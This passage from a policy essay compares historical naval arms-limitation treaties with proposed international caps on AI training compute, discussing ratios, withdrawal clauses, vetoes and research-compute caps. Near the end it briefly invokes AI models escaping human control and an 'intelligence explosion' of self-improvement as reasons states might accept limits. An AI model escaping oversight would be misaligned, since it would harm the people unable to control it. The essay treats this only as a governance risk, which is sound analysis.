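Finke recommends a term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A member could also withdraw at four months' notice if extraordinary events occurred. He bases this notice period on the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members would have time to leave and stay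 ahead.

### Equal ceilings and rising shares

The best naval evidence for equal ceilings is the limit on the size of each battleship, which lasted longer than the ratio. But Japan did not keep to that limit, even though it applied equally to every country, because the Japanese navy wanted better battleships than the Americans had.

An equal ceiling on training runs hurts the leading country more, because that country gives up larger runs and may lose its lead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to copy and less advanced methods to steal. That would reduce the American loss but not remove it. Daley raises the more serious objection that a leader expecting a temporary advantage to become permanent has little reason to accept even monitoring, because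 monitoring would warn its rival and weaken that advantage.

Requiring equal totals would go further than setting equal ceilings. Davis's argument that equal fleets would not give equal security is much weaker for compute, since chips can serve users on the other side of the world without leaving their data centre. A lower-ranked country would therefore have a better case for parity than Japan had. But the leader would have to give up far more than in the naval case. If China had a seventh of American compute, the United States would have to give up six-sevenths of its own to match it.

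Countries could instead agree that the lower share would rise on fixed dates. Under the 5:3 division, B might go from 30 units to 35 after three years and 40 after six, while A stayed at 50. A would keep all its chips, but its lead over B would fall from 20 units to 10. This would partly answer Goldstein and Salib's objection that China will refuse to be permanently second. It would also weaken the belief that Ward considers most dangerous, that other states will never let a country rise.

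The naval powers never scheduled increases in Japan's overall share. In heavy cruisers, the 1930 London treaty instead had Japan's share fall as the last American ships entered service. Katō Kanji judged that treaty against the higher share Japan already had, so even a rising share might disappoint a country that was catching up faster than the treaty allowed. The leading country would also have to promise its rival a larger share years in advance, without knowing how that rival would behave.

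Regular reviews would be more flexible. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel should revise compute thresholds as algorithms improve. A panel could also revise national shares, but those shares would depend much more on politics than on technical evidence, and each review would encourage governments to make the competing claims of need that Hughes tried to keep out of the negotiations in 1921.

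### Expiry dates and notice

A low rank is easier to accept when it has an expiry date. Japan's naval leaders opposed the London treaty in 1930 but did not stop it from taking effect. The expiry date also let Japan leave legally, so opponents of the limits did not have to break them openly.

The drawback of a fixed end date is that everyone can prepare for it. The Japanese navy began planning the *Yamato* class two years before the limits expired, and it aimed its publicity campaign at the conference due in 1935. Finke expects AI companies to use the last years of an agreement in the same way if they think it will not continue. A pause with a fixed end also gives the leading country's rivals time to collect chips and improve their methods, so the leader may restart with a smaller lead.

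Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could catch up, partly because of the naval treaty's relative success. The treaty gives this view some support, since no power could leave just by giving notice until the end of 1936. If the treaty had required only four months' notice, Japan could have left twenty months earlier, in April 1935, when the American rebuilding had barely begun. Finke's clause is harder to use because it requires extraordinary events, but a government can usually find some to cite.

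The naval rule that one country's notice freed all five powers was also useful. Finke proposes individual withdrawal, which could leave the remaining members bound while the departing country trained larger models. They could give notice too, but they would be four months behind unless they had acted at once. The R Street Institute's fear that a country will leave while its former partners remain constrained therefore applies better to Finke's clause than to the treaty the institute criticises. But freeing everyone at once lets a single unhappy member destroy the whole agreement.

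### Compensation and a voice in the rules

The freeze on Pacific bases compensated Japan for its lower ratio, and the United States gave up fairly little by agreeing to it. But the freeze did not satisfy the officers who wanted 70 percent, and the public could see the ratio more easily than the lack of docks at Guam.

The draft by Scher and colleagues contains a possible equivalent for China. Members could normally expect approval to buy AI chips from one another for use at monitored sites. Taken literally, this would end much of the American embargo on advanced chips for China. Buying chipmaking equipment would still require the agreement of every member of the governing council. China might value the chips highly, but the Americans would take a greater risk than they did at Guam. They regained the right to build bases when the naval treaty ended, but they could not recover the chips China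 had bought if a compute treaty ended.

Safety research might be an easier concession. The Carnegie Endowment argues that both countries would benefit from sharing advances in testing and safeguards, and that some of those advances may well come from China. An exchange would also let each side appear as a contributor, but it would do less to compensate a country for giving up military or economic power.

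Countries can also share the power to set the rules. Hitler welcomed a low limit that Germany had negotiated for itself, while France worried when Britain, the United States and Japan began to settle the ratio without it. Japan's place among those three helped it in 1922, but helped it less by 1930, when Wakatsuki complained that the other two had worked together against him.

Scher and colleagues would let the United States and China each veto changes to the limits. This would give China an equal voice despite its smaller stock of chips. Either country could block a reduction in the ceiling, so the United States could not tighten the limits for long without China's agreement. If the ceiling stayed the same, it would in effect grow looser every year as algorithms improved. The head of the technical body could lower it in an emergency, but only for thirty days without the council's approval.

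Other countries would lose more status. The draft requires written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so a British university could need a Chinese inspector's approval. A different version on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence, gives this task to an international agency. Under that version, a run is approved automatically after thirty days unless the agency objects or asks for more time. Both versions set the same ceiling for everyone, but the second is much less likely to make other countries feel subordinate to the United States and China.

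### Private owners and civilian uses

Governments owned the battleships they scrapped and could stop building more by refusing to pay for them, whereas companies own most AI chips. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) points out that the heads of AI companies, not governments, make the main decisions about releasing powerful models. Scher and colleagues would let companies keep large data centres under monitoring, and suggest that the American government could compensate owners if it had to take their chips. A compute treaty would therefore need cooperation from firms with a direct interest in its terms, as well as from military staffs like the one that turned against the naval treaty.

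The financial incentives are also reversed. Finance ministers liked naval limits because a cancelled battleship saved public money and deprived nobody of a useful service. Chips can be used to earn revenue, help with medical research and write software, so a cap on them could reduce a country's income. Katō Tomosaburō accepted a lower rank partly because Japan could not afford a naval race, a reason that would not apply to a country with profitable AI companies.

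A limit on how companies use their chips could protect some of these benefits. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose audited reports of each company's computing and a cap on the share it uses to make AI more capable. In their illustration, a company cuts that share from 64 to 19 percent and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

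Capping this research at the same percentage of each country's computing power would preserve the countries' order without stating it in the treaty. If country A had 70 units of computing power and country B had 30, a 15 percent cap would leave them 10.5 and 4.5 units for the research. B's government might find a shared rule easier to defend than a ratio, but inspectors would have to distinguish research from ordinary business on the same chips.

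### A reason to comply without a higher rank

A Japanese battleship threatened Japan's enemies, and Japan was no safer for leaving it unbuilt unless they held back too. Advanced AI, however, might endanger the country that builds it. Finke assumes that the important risks threaten all of humanity, including states that do not develop AI. If a lower-ranked government believed this, it would have its own reason to avoid dangerous training, whatever its share of the world's chips. It would also want the leading country to stop, since that country could run the largest training programmes.

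Katō Kanji could believe that leaving the naval treaty would make Japan safer. The most hopeful difference with computing power is that an official who thought a forbidden AI model might escape human control could not believe that training one would make their country safer, even if the existing limits were humiliating.

Fear of the technology gives a country a reason to accept limits, but not necessarily a lower limit than its rival's. B could reply that an equal ceiling would make both countries just as safe as an unequal one, or safer if A had to make the larger cut. B might even threaten to refuse any limit short of parity, since A would also suffer from an accident in B.

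The argument also depends on what leaders believe. Scher and colleagues judged that, as of mid-2025, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. If people in the lower-ranked country saw the danger as an American excuse for holding them back, the safety argument would be much less persuasive, and their government would have to defend the ranking on other grounds.
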